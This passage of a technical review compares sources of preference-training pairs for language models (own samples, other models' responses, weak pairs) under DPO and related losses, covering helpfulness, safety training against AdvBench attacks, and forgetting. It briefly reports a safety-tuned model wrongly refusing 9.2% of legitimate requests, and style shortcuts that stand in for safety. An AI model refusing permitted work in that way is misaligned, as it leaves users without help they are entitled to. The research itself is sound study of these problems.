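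Phi-2 did slightly better with other models' pairs throughout. But AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points, and most of Phi-2's differences are not much larger than that. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another weak model, rose from 5.4% to 7.2% with UltraFeedback and fell to 4.9% with its own samples. Pythia-6.9B, also weak, stayed below 3% with both.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models' own samples. Each UltraFeedback pair contained a response that GPT-4 had picked as the best of four, whereas each on-policy pair came from only two samples. SLiC-HF drew eight samples per prompt, and RSO drew 64. With more candidates from Zephyr, the ranker could have picked a better response and formed pairs with a clearer contrast.

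Zephyr's answers were also very short at first, averaging 824 characters. The average rose to 1,903 after one round of training on UltraFeedback, but only to 1,278 after one round on Zephyr's own samples. The win rates correct for length, but a model that usually writes a few sentences is unlikely to produce a thorough answer in two attempts. Longer answers aren't always better. When a test prompt asked for an appropriate word to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress", the original Zephyr answered "Red", while the version with the highest win rate gave a numbered list of ten kinds of dress.

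In the first round, the better source of responses for each model was the same with the SLiC-HF loss as with DPO, but the differences were smaller. Llama-3 reached 28.9% with UltraFeedback and 31.1% with its own samples, and Zephyr reached 17.7% and 15.3%. In the second round, Zephyr again gained more from its own samples once it had trained on UltraFeedback (25.3% against 21.6%). But Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when its own samples followed UltraFeedback, a sequence that had taken it to 40.6% with DPO. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the losses caused this but do not investigate further. Without the length correction, the model's win rate was only 5.1%, so its answers had probably become very short. SLiC-HF's hinge compares raw log-probabilities, which depend on length, so a drift in length is a plausible cause, as is a single bad run.

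### Two stages of training

To explain these results, Sun and colleagues divide preference training into two stages, which they call preference injection and preference fine-tuning. In the first, the model has learned little about what people prefer and benefits most from diverse pairs. In the second, it already writes reasonable answers and benefits most from high-quality pairs. Zephyr moved from the first stage to the second during its round on UltraFeedback, Llama-3 began in the second, and Phi-2 stayed in the first.

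They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but, like its own samples, came from a single model. The table shows how many points each source added to Zephyr's win rate.

| Pairs written by | Before any preference training | After one round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Various models (UltraFeedback) | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
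| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's pairs were no more useful than Zephyr's own, although Llama-3's responses were good. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly drawn Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen one in 58.8% of comparisons, after correcting for length. Something else about UltraFeedback therefore mattered more in that round than who wrote the pairs. In the second round, switching from UltraFeedback to Llama-3's pairs gave more than half the benefit of switching to Zephyr's own. Without the length correction, it gave the full benefit, with win rates of 37.0% and 36.9%.

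It is less clear that UltraFeedback's advantage should be called diversity. Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which fluctuated more for UltraFeedback during training. This captures how much two responses to the same prompt differ, but it is a poor measure of the variety of the whole dataset. Two responses from different models, one of them preselected, are also likely to differ more in quality, so the first-round result could come from this larger gap.

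### Which stage is a model in?

Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing the source of responses. For each of 2,000 prompts, the model writes two responses, and the ranker compares each of them with each of the two responses in the existing dataset. If the model's own responses win more than half of these 8,000 comparisons, the model is in the second stage and should train on its own samples; otherwise, it should train on the existing pairs. They estimate that the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass through the training data.

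Zephyr's responses won 40% of the comparisons before preference training, or about 3,200, so the test correctly favoured UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback they won 66%, and the test correctly favoured Zephyr's own samples. Llama-3 began at 62% and Phi-2 at 23%. (The published formula for the score has the two counts the other way round, but only this reading fits the algorithm and the results.)

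The theory behind the test starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, defined by

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, $\pi_G$ gives the preferred response 2.7 times the probability of the other. Sun and colleagues argue that the better pairs come from whichever source is closer to $\pi_G$. They measure closeness by how often a source's own probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the judge does. Nobody can compute those probabilities for UltraFeedback's mixture of models, so they assume that each source always assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's. Under that assumption, a source's ranking matches the judge's exactly when the judge prefers its response, so the measure becomes how often the judge prefers that source's responses.

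These are strong assumptions. The trained models did assign higher probability to their own samples in 84% to 97% of comparisons, but nobody can check the assumption for UltraFeedback. It is also unclear whether the best pairs come from $\pi_G$, for the same reason that they need not come from $\pi^*$. Taken literally, $\pi_G$ would produce almost nothing but gibberish, because there are so many possible gibberish texts, even though an answer with a reward 20 points higher would be about 500 million times as likely as any one of them.

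In effect, the test measures whose responses the judge prefers, which is useful to know even without the theory. It predicted the better source in 22 of 24 cases across five models and both losses, although in eight cases the two sources finished less than a point apart. One of the two failures was the collapse of Llama-3. The other was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on them then added only 5.5 points, while training on UltraFeedback added 8.5.

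Sun and colleagues attribute the Zephyr failure to the low quality of its samples. When GPT-4 Turbo compared these samples with only UltraFeedback's chosen responses, it preferred Zephyr's just 46% of the time, after correction for length. A different judge and a slightly different comparison would therefore have reversed the recommendation. The test also leaves out the contrast within each pair, which Sun and colleagues consider the main factor in the first stage.

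### Does the chosen response set the limit?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* puts more weight on how good the chosen response is than on who wrote it. Its argument rests on a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

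A response becomes more likely relative to others if it is more frequent among the chosen responses than among the rejected. The formula holds whether or not preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. When the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel, leaving $\pi_w$. The researchers conclude from this that it would be unreasonable to expect a policy much better than the chosen responses.

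That conclusion depends on β, because a small β exaggerates the difference between the chosen and rejected data and can make the policy far better than its chosen data. Suppose a prompt has one good and one poor response. The reference model gives the good one 50% of the time, and it makes up 50% of the rejected data and 60% of the chosen data. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the value in the paper's experiments, the odds in favour of the good response are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives it 98% of the time.

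The formula also assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. Real datasets usually contain each response only once, so the ratio of frequencies is meaningful only for features that many responses share, such as correct arithmetic or a numbered list.

The experiments give the quality argument better support. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released Llama model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response made much less difference. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, while varying the rejected one moved it only between 19.2% and 20.9%. When the researchers kept the same chosen responses and widened the quality gap by making the rejected ones worse, the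 win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Plain fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8%, nearly as high as DPO with the best and worst responses (36.5%). The chosen responses were evidently good enough to imitate, so using the rejected ones as well added little. In SLiC-HF, however, the rejected responses produced most of the gain. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered more on some tests than others. Replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 56.1 to 62.2, but raised accuracy on grade-school math only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

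Good chosen data also seems to make a model's own samples more useful, as the earlier test with 10% on-policy data suggested. That test added the best of eight responses from the model itself, so the chosen response was compared with one of similar quality. With good chosen responses, the added samples also raised the mathematics score by 1.4 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.9, and increasing their share to 20% brought no further improvement. With poorer chosen responses, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 may have been nearer 1 point than the reported 1.9, because the reported gain is measured against the wrong baseline for their quality. Their average reward score matches the middle of the five quality levels, which had a baseline of 26.7%, but the comparison uses the 25.8% baseline of the level below.

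### Can training change responses that never appear?

The same paper claims that DPO cannot selectively promote an excellent response missing from the data. It bases this claim on a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data.

The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio to the reference model separately. Under that assumption, an unseen response has no gradient, so its log-ratio stays the same. The theorem therefore holds for scores before normalisation but not for probabilities, which have to sum to one. Suppose that responses A and B each have a probability of 45%, C has 10%, and the data only compare A with B. A step that raises A's score by 1 and lowers B's by 1 leaves C's score unchanged but reduces C's probability to 6.7%.

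Shared parameters are the larger problem because they let training greatly change the probabilities of responses that weren't in the training data. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became much more likely to say "Yes".

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a family of policies minimises the DPO loss, and advises against DPO when the data cover the possible answers poorly. The policy that training reaches depends on how the model generalises from the pairs it has seen, and sometimes it generalises well beyond them.

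### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if both are worse than its own. Fine-tuning on the better response alone would make the model worse.

Their clearest demonstration uses a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer, and the researchers trained it on answers with only two or three.

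| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning on three-section answers reduced the number of sections the model wrote towards three. DPO trained it to write more sections, and it went far beyond anything in the data, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. This is strong evidence against the idea that unseen responses keep their probability. It also shows a risk, because the pairs favored more sections without setting a limit. The increasingly long summaries from direct calibration in SLiC-HF may have had a similar cause.

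Geng and colleagues found a useful version of the effect when they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of responses from two small models in the same family. They always labeled the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without using a ranker. They compared the resulting model with the released one trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had rated responses from much stronger models.

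| Preference pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1% |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8% |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original data. The trained model ended up well ahead of Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote its chosen responses and averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks and scores 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Even chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averages 11.4 points below the starting model, improved the starting model by 2.1 points. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT as the starting model, training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs gave a score of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

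Model size was a reasonable substitute for a ranker. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the size-based ones gave a score of 62.9. Not using GPT-4o saved about $10,000 in labelling, and generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the computation that the original recipe needed.

These results fit poorly with the idea that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well the trained model can perform. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used the same starting model, and training on its best UltraFeedback pairs gave 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 36.1% from Qwen's weak pairs. The prompts, number of pairs and generation settings differed, so the comparison is only rough. But if the quality of the chosen responses were decisive, training on a 3-billion-parameter model's responses should not have come so close.

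### How large a gap, and between which models?

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. The benefit of training grew with the average difference between the paired models' ratings up to about 0.55, and larger differences added nothing. The absolute quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly when they came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones helped little.

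This only partly conflicts with the quality argument. In the earlier experiments, the quality of the chosen responses had a large effect on AlpacaEval 2 scores, which measure how much a judge likes an answer. Most of the 11 benchmarks here test knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following, so they are closer to the mathematics test, where the quality of the chosen responses changed the score by only one point. Both sets of results suggest that chosen responses need to be reasonably good, but they differ on how much further improvements in quality help.

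A positive gap between the chosen and rejected responses did not always help. Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when it was trained on pairs with the chosen response from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the model writes, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour. Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure when both responses came from a much stronger policy.

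Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a vector whose accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector. Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's moves its vector along the difference between the teachers' vectors. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. If every vector has length 1, the teachers' components in the true direction are 0.59 and 0.31, so their difference pushes the student 0.28 in that direction. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which add up to a push of about 1.25 if they are unrelated. But in a space with many dimensions, those errors are almost at right angles to the student's own and do little to reinforce them. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

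The proof makes the generous assumption that the teachers' errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. If the student and the better teacher share a mistake that the worse teacher doesn't make, training will strengthen it. A ranker's systematic errors cause the same kind of harm in sample-and-rank.

None of these runs used the starting model's own ranked samples, so they do not show whether weak pairs can beat sample-and-rank. The closest test paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses with those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama and always labelled its own as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

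### Why other models' pairs sometimes add little

*CroCo*, the cross-lingual study from 2026, got a much less favourable result with another model's responses. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. A reward model scored 64 responses to each prompt, and the best was paired with one about two standard deviations below the average score. The largest gain in any of seven European languages was 1.7 points on a set of reading, knowledge and language tests, compared with 3.6 when EuroLLM trained on its own responses. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the responses being on-policy rather than from their quality.

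The evidence for this is thin. When training covered all seven languages together, EuroLLM's own responses did better in five, but the average gain was only 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 for aya-3B's. The two sets of responses probably also differed in sampling temperature. In the main experiments, the researchers sampled from EuroLLM at a temperature of 0.7 and from aya-3B at 0.1. At 0.1, a token twice as likely as another becomes about 1,000 times as likely, so 64 responses to one prompt will often be nearly identical. If the off-policy test reused those responses, as seems likely, its pairs had much less contrast. Given the delta learning results, such pairs would probably produce a small gain whichever model wrote them.

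The starting model probably matters too. The next table compares *CroCo*'s result with four from Geng and colleagues, all using DPO on pairs that weaker models wrote. The benchmarks differ, so only the broad pattern is informative.

| Starting model | Earlier training | Pairs | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning only | Qwen 3B over 1.5B | +6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning only | Qwen 3B over 1.5B | +5.0 |
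| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Full post-training | UltraFeedback without stronger models | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Full post-training | UltraFeedback without stronger models | +0.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B-Instruct | Full post-training | Two responses from aya-3B | +0.2 |

The large gains all came from models with no earlier preference training. Once a model has finished post-training, weak pairs add about a point or less, and *CroCo*'s result no longer looks unusual. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also gained little from UltraFeedback but a great deal from its own samples. Early in preference training, then, a model may mainly need clear examples of what is better, which other models can provide. Once it has learned the obvious differences, further improvement depends more on comparisons between its own responses.

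One result in *CroCo* is also consistent with delta learning. aya-3B's responses were too weak for EuroLLM to imitate, but training on comparisons between them did little harm. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on aya-3B's best responses in all seven languages lowered its scores by 3.4 to 10.3 points, while DPO on the pairs never lowered them by more than 0.7 points.

A cleaner test would take one model straight after supervised fine-tuning and compare its own samples with another model's at the same quality gap. The Zephyr experiment with Llama-3's pairs comes closest. In both sets, each pair consisted of two samples from a single model, drawn with the same settings and labelled by the same ranker. In the first round, the two sets raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.6 and 5.4 points.

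## Does the source of the pairs affect safety training and forgetting?

Most of the evidence so far concerns how helpful a model's answers are. Safety training aims instead to make a model refuse a small class of requests without changing much else. In the main experiment on safety training, a model's own ranked samples worked better than pairs from any other source, although the labels may explain part of the advantage. Training on a model's own samples is less reliable for preserving earlier abilities, at least when the model generates them only once.

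### Seven sources of safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used supervised fine-tuning on general and safety data, then DPO on 10,000 pairs, varying only the source of the pairs. The prompts came from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of risky requests with human-labelled responses. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of replies rated 5.

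| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who decided | Average attack success | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response in the dataset | The model's own | Nobody, fixed by source | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model of the same family | The model's own | Nobody, fixed by source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o | The model's own | Nobody, fixed by source | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
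| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same 11 | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own samples | Worst of its own samples | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Sample-and-rank had a lower attack success rate on all six models than direct calibration on the original dataset or any other source of pairs. The pattern was the same with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

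The largest gaps in the table partly reflect how the pairs were labelled, as well as who wrote the responses. With the three worst sources, the outside response was always labelled as the chosen one, without a check that it was safer. If the model had refused and GPT-4o had partly complied, the pair trained the model to prefer partial compliance. When the same reward model labelled everything, the model's own samples led the pool of 11 models by 8 points and the pool of six by 14. At 100 requests per model, a rate near 30% has a sampling error of almost 5 points, so the lead is uncertain for some individual models, but it was always in the same direction.

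A cruder measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, gives a different result. By this measure, the pool of 11 models did at least as well as own samples on every model, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54%. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, since one Mistral model scored 89% on the keyword measure and 3% on GPT-4o's. Still, many of the replies that GPT-4o rated harmless were evidently not ordinary refusals. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether the safest models refused harmless requests. They give no attack success rates from before DPO, so the worst pairs may have made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

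### How style can take the place of safety

Their explanation is that the policy learns to tell the writers apart instead of learning what is safe. Suppose that model A writes every chosen response and model B every rejected one. A uses a numbered list in 90% of its responses and B in 20%. A rule that prefers the response with a list, and guesses when both or neither have one, would identify the chosen response 85% of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the general formula:

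$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature.

The same arithmetic applies to features that matter, such as safety. If A's responses are safe 80% of the time and B's 40%, safety predicts the label only 70% of the time. The presence of a list then predicts the label better than safety does, and DPO can lower its loss by teaching the model to write lists. This doesn't teach the model to be safe, because a numbered list can contain steps for breaking into a house as well as reasons not to.

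Collecting more pairs from A and B doesn't help, because the difference between the two writers stays the same. Overall rates can also be misleading. If A uses more lists than B in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the totals may match, but a model can easily distinguish the two and learn a separate shortcut for each.

The shortcut disappears if A and B each write the chosen response half the time. It also disappears in sample-and-rank, where one model writes both responses, unless the ranker favours a style.

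The training curves fit this account. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, after which the policy could learn little more from the pairs. The loss fell slowly when the model wrote both responses. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but the chosen and rejected responses overlapped much more when both came from the model.

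Across the six models and all the sources, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could separate the two responses moderately well, so making the responses as similar as possible isn't best either. Training can go badly wrong when they are too alike, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where most pairs contrasted one refusal with another.

It is unclear which surface features weakened the safety training. Wang and colleagues tried three corrections to the data that paired human-preferred responses with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% without correction, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses. With 100 test requests, these differences could be due to chance. The policy could have used some other difference each time, so the shortcut remains a plausible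 explanation, but no one has confirmed it by removing the shortcut.

### More writers or fewer?

Curci and colleagues recommend using more models to write the responses, which seems to contradict *More is Less*. They tested the delta learning recipe, in which a larger model's response is the chosen one and a smaller model's is the rejected one. On grade-school mathematics, a classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and headings, ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

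The recipe also worked much worse than on Geng and colleagues' larger models. After supervised fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks from its original preference data, in which many writers produced the responses and a language model judged them. When trained instead on responses to the same prompts from fixed pairs of writers, it lost an average of 0.1 points.

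To separate the effect of the number of writers from that of the judge, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores to choose the preferred ones. The average gain was 1.5 points for a small Qwen model, up from 0.6 with fixed pairs, and 2.0 for a small Gemma model, up from 0.8. A third model gained slightly and Mistral-7B not at all, and all the results were well below those from the judged data. Using more writers therefore helps somewhat, but careful labels seem to matter more.

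The two studies agree more than their recommendations suggest. In both, the worst data came from using one fixed writer for all the preferred responses and another for all the rejected ones, and drawing responses from a mixed pool of writers did better. Curci and colleagues didn't test safety or the model's own samples, so their results don't contradict the other study's finding that training on the model's own samples is even safer than training on a mixed pool.

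### When the model rarely gives the safe answer

Sample-and-rank can choose a refusal only if the model writes one. If a model refuses each harmful request 2% of the time, eight samples per request will include a refusal for about 15% of requests, and 64 samples for about 73%. For the other requests, the ranker can only pick the least bad of several harmful answers, so DPO learns only the difference between two harmful answers.

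Other faults can survive in the same way. If 95% of a model's answers share a fault, only about one random pair in ten contrasts an answer that has it with one that doesn't. If the ranker also slightly prefers the faulty answers, training will make the fault more common. Direct evidence of this is scarce. *CroCo* attributes the weak online results to its ranker's biases but does not measure any particular bias.

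In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe safety training for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to make the fine-tuned model refuse unsafe requests, and took those refusals as the chosen responses. They had also tried refusals written by people, to which the model assigned very low probability. Training on those made the model refuse too often and forget earlier abilities, while training on its own refusals caused neither problem. They report no figures for the comparison, but it is one of the few direct tests of the two sources in which the pairs were otherwise much the same.

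But self-written refusals don't always work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make small Brazilian Portuguese models refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one, the model wrote both the chosen refusals and the rejected harmful answers. By the end of training, it ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

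The training log shows how this could happen. The chosen refusals had an average implied reward of 0.85. With β at 0.1, this means their log-probability had risen by an average of 8.5, making them about 4,900 times as likely. If the total probability of refusing had started at one in ten million and grown by the same factor, the model would still refuse only about once in 2,000 attempts. DPO also failed on pairs from other sources, so a poor choice of writer does not fully explain the failure.

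Supervised fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, did raise the second-generation model's refusal rate, from about 1–3% to 97.2% on 218 new harmful requests. The model also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate requests. Wang and colleagues had also fine-tuned their models on safety data before DPO. A model that almost never refuses probably needs this fine-tuning before it trains on preference pairs, whatever their source.

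### Does training on own samples preserve earlier abilities?

Training on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They taught it mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell when the model was fine-tuned on other models' correct answers.

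They found that forgetting depends on how far the new policy $\pi$ is from the starting model $\pi_0$ on the new task's prompts, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%. Rewarding the model's own correct answers might change these to 79%, 20% and 1%. Imitating a teacher that always writes B might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both policies are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 1.6 for the first and 3.2 for the second.

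This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on outside data can therefore cause little forgetting if the data stays close to what the model would already do.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to sample-and-rank. They fine-tuned models on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, and compared this with fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers and with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of points the models lost on tasks other than the one they were learning.

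| Model and new task | Another model's answers | Own answers, sampled once | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

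Training a model on one batch of its own answers caused less forgetting than training it on another model's answers in three cases and more in the other three. When new answers were sampled at the start of each epoch, the Qwen models showed mild forgetting or none, with similar or higher accuracy on the new task. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to the fresh samples.

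They also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. When the small Llama model learned general knowledge, training on its own answers produced less divergence but more forgetting than training on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. Divergence is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two data sources will cause more.

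Reinforcement learning forgets less even though its objective is mode-seeking and might be expected to abandon old peaks in the distribution. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, it did abandon the old peak when the policy had only one, which had to move from the old task to the new. When the policy had a separate peak for each task, reinforcement learning moved only the peak for the new task, whereas the mode-covering objective of fine-tuning also drew probability away from the old one.

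### What this means for preference pairs

Neither study of forgetting tested DPO on a model's own pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the closest test, which trained a model on science questions with SimPO, a loss that compares two responses without a reference model. Other models wrote both the correct and the incorrect responses, and the trained model forgot about as much as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the model forgot as little when it learned only from its own correct samples as when it also learned from its incorrect ones. In this setting, forgetting depended more on who wrote the responses than on whether training made any of them less likely.

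DPO seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning, as in *CroCo*, probably because each pair loses influence as training proceeds. Wang and colleagues also ran DPO on general prompts with all their sources, and each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most two points between sources. That average can hide a loss on one benchmark. One Mistral model scored 47% on a test of general knowledge after training on the original pairs, 43% with its own samples and 37% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but a higher TruthfulQA score masked the drop with GPT-4o.

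Style may link forgetting to the safety results. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model of classification that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because fitting their style also shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers. Real language models are far more complicated, but if the same effect occurs in them, it would help explain why human-written refusals damaged the Bilibili model.

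Developers who want to keep using outside data could mix in some of the model's own responses. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes having the model answer prompts from earlier stages before each new stage of training, then adding the best-scoring answers to the new data. The model is already likely to produce these answers, so training on them changes it little at first, but counteracts drift if it begins. The method is for supervised fine-tuning, but developers could also add such answers when calibrating directly on human pairs.

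## How often must the samples be renewed, and what do developers do?

Every fresh batch of samples delays training. Developers can avoid the delay by using fixed pairs, or they can draw new samples once, a few times, or at every training step. Renewing the samples usually helps if the ranker is good, but later renewals tend to add less. Several recent developers have instead trained on fixed pairs from other models.

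### What a round costs

In one round of sample-and-rank, a model writes responses, a ranker orders them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Developers who sample only once use responses from the SFT model. Iterative DPO repeats the round several times, each time with responses from the latest policy. Online DPO runs a round at every training step, so the policy answers a few dozen prompts and trains on the resulting pairs before answering the next few dozen. Guo and colleagues introduced this version in 2024 in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, with a language model as the ranker.

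Suppose a developer has 60,000 prompts and samples eight responses to each. A reward model then has to score 480,000 responses. A pairwise ranker needs 420,000 comparisons for knockout tournaments, or 1.68 million to compare every possible pair. If the responses average 500 tokens, the language model generates 240 million tokens. This takes three hours and 20 minutes on a machine that generates 20,000 tokens a second, or 25 minutes on eight such machines. The table assumes that each training step uses 64 prompts.

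| Procedure | Responses sampled | Times training waits for samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | None | 0 |
| One batch from the SFT model | 480,000 | 1 |
| Three rounds, each with a third of the prompts | 480,000 | 3 |
| Three rounds, each with all the prompts | 1,440,000 | 3 |
| New samples every ten steps | 480,000 | 94 |
| New samples at every step | 480,000 | 938 |

Renewing the samples more often doesn't require more of them if the policy sees each prompt only once, but training must pause at each renewal for at least as long as the longest response takes to generate. If that is 40 seconds, the pauses in online training add up to more than ten hours, however many machines are available. Renewing every ten steps reduces this to about an hour. Being able to sample everything in parallel was also SLiC-HF's main advantage over PPO.

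Measured training times show a similar pattern. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO took 0.92 hours on fixed pairs and 2.67 hours over three rounds.

### Why each round can make the next more useful

In their work on coverage improvement, Kim and colleagues prove that new samples can become more informative as the policy improves. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that every policy has the form

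$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\big)$$

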